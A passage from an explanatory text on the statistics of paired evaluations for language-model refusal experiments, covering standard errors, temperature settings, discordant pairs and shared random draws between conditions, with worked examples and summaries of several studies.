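For a fixed number of answers, adding new requests improves precision at least as much as repeating the same ones. In the borderline example, 200 requests with five answers each per condition give a standard error of 1.6 points, and 1,000 similar requests with one answer each per condition give 1.4. Repetition makes sense if suitable requests are hard to find, or if the researcher wants to estimate d_i for individual requests.

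The measured variance of d_i between requests includes noise from sampling only a few answers per request. With five answers per condition, the measured differences in the borderline example have a variance of 0.01 + 0.20/5 = 0.05, five times the true value. The nurse sentence's effect would therefore appear to vary much more between requests than it does. Wang subtracts an estimate of the sampling noise. Without that correction, the estimated data noise in a test with five answers per question was off by about 70%, regardless of the number of questions.

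All these standard errors treat the 200 requests as a sample from a larger population. If the researcher cares only about these 200, the data noise doesn't count, and the standard error for the stable changes is zero because running the experiment again would give the same result.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove prediction noise because it changes the quantity being measured. If the model always chooses the more likely outcome, a fall in the chance of refusal from 95% to 55% doesn't show up, while a fall from 55% to 45% looks like a switch from always refusing to never refusing. Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers. *RCCM* (2026), a study of reasoning prompts, collected 960 answers again with the temperature at zero and the seed unchanged. Only 230 matched the original text exactly, and 78 changed between correct and incorrect.

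### How much pairing has gained in practice

Yildirim's results allow a rough calculation for personalization and refusal. If adding the mental health disclosure to Opus 4.5's plain biography produced 28 discordant pairs among the 176 benign tasks, the paired variance is about 32% of the unpaired variance, and pairing reduces the standard error from 5.2 to 2.9 percentage points. Without pairing, the p-value before correction for multiple tests would have been about 0.13 instead of 0.013.

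Comparisons between different models show gains of a similar size. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons among five open models on a public leaderboard, the unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, though Miller's own sample-size formula is for paired data. In human ratings of English–German translations, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) found that the unpaired design had, on average, 2.28 times the variance of the paired one.

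The gain can also be close to zero. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 image classifiers on clean and altered versions of the same pictures. The design resembles a paired refusal test, with each picture corresponding to a request and the alteration to the context. The paired variance was 32% of the unpaired variance for digital distortions, 55% for photographs of a screen and 87% for photographs of prints, rising to 98% under the harshest print conditions.

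In those conditions, the classifiers got nearly every altered picture wrong. When almost all outcomes in one condition are the same, they can't vary much with the outcomes in the other, so pairing removes little variance. The same would happen if a context made a model answer almost everything. Suppose a context cut refusals from 60% to 2% of requests. Even if the model also refused all of that 2% without the context, pairing would reduce the variance by only 6%, though a drop that large is easy to detect without pairing.

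Pairing also gains little if the requests are all alike. If the model refused every request with 60% probability without the nurse sentence and 50% with it, b would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and c would be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The paired variance would then be 0.49/n, the same as the unpaired variance. A test set of only borderline requests, like those Jordan selected, is closer to this case than a varied set is. Repeated answers are more useful for such a set.

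The correlation can be negative if a context makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse and refuse requests it would otherwise answer. The paired standard error is then larger than the unpaired one. It is still the right one to report because the same requests appear in both conditions, and the unpaired error would overstate the precision.

### Sharing the random numbers

Researchers can remove some of the prediction noise by using the same random numbers in both conditions. A model samples each word by combining its probabilities with a random draw, and the seed determines the sequence of draws. In the simplest case, the model refuses if a draw between 0 and 1 is below the chance of refusal. A borderline request might have an 80% chance of refusal without the nurse sentence and a 60% chance with it. A draw of 0.3 then leads to a refusal in both conditions, a draw of 0.7 leads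 to a refusal only without the sentence, and no draw leads to a refusal only with the sentence.

For the 200 requests in the example, b would fall from 0.16 to 0.10 and c from 0.06 to zero. The difference would still be 10 points, but its standard error would drop from 3.2 to 2.1 points. Sharing the draws makes the two answers to a request more alike, as carryover does, but it causes no bias because it doesn't change the refusal rate in either condition.

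Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, tested this for comparisons between models. On multiple-choice questions, comparing two Llama models of different sizes took 40% fewer samples for the same error, and comparing very similar models took up to 75% fewer. There was essentially no gain when the models were very different. *Cord* (2026), which concerns a different type of language model, proves that when several settings are tried on one prompt, sharing the draws never increases the variance of the difference between them. Sharing has no effect if the model always picks the most probable word.

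Adding one sentence about the user should change a model's outputs less than switching to a model of a different size, which favors the method. But a refusal usually takes more than one word, and once the two replies diverge, the same random draws apply to different sentences, so the outcomes may no longer be linked. This could happen early if the model reasons at length before replying. The researcher also needs control over the sampling, which open-weight models allow but many commercial APIs don't. Neither study tested refusal or changed the information the model had about the user, so the size of the gain for personalization experiments is unknown.
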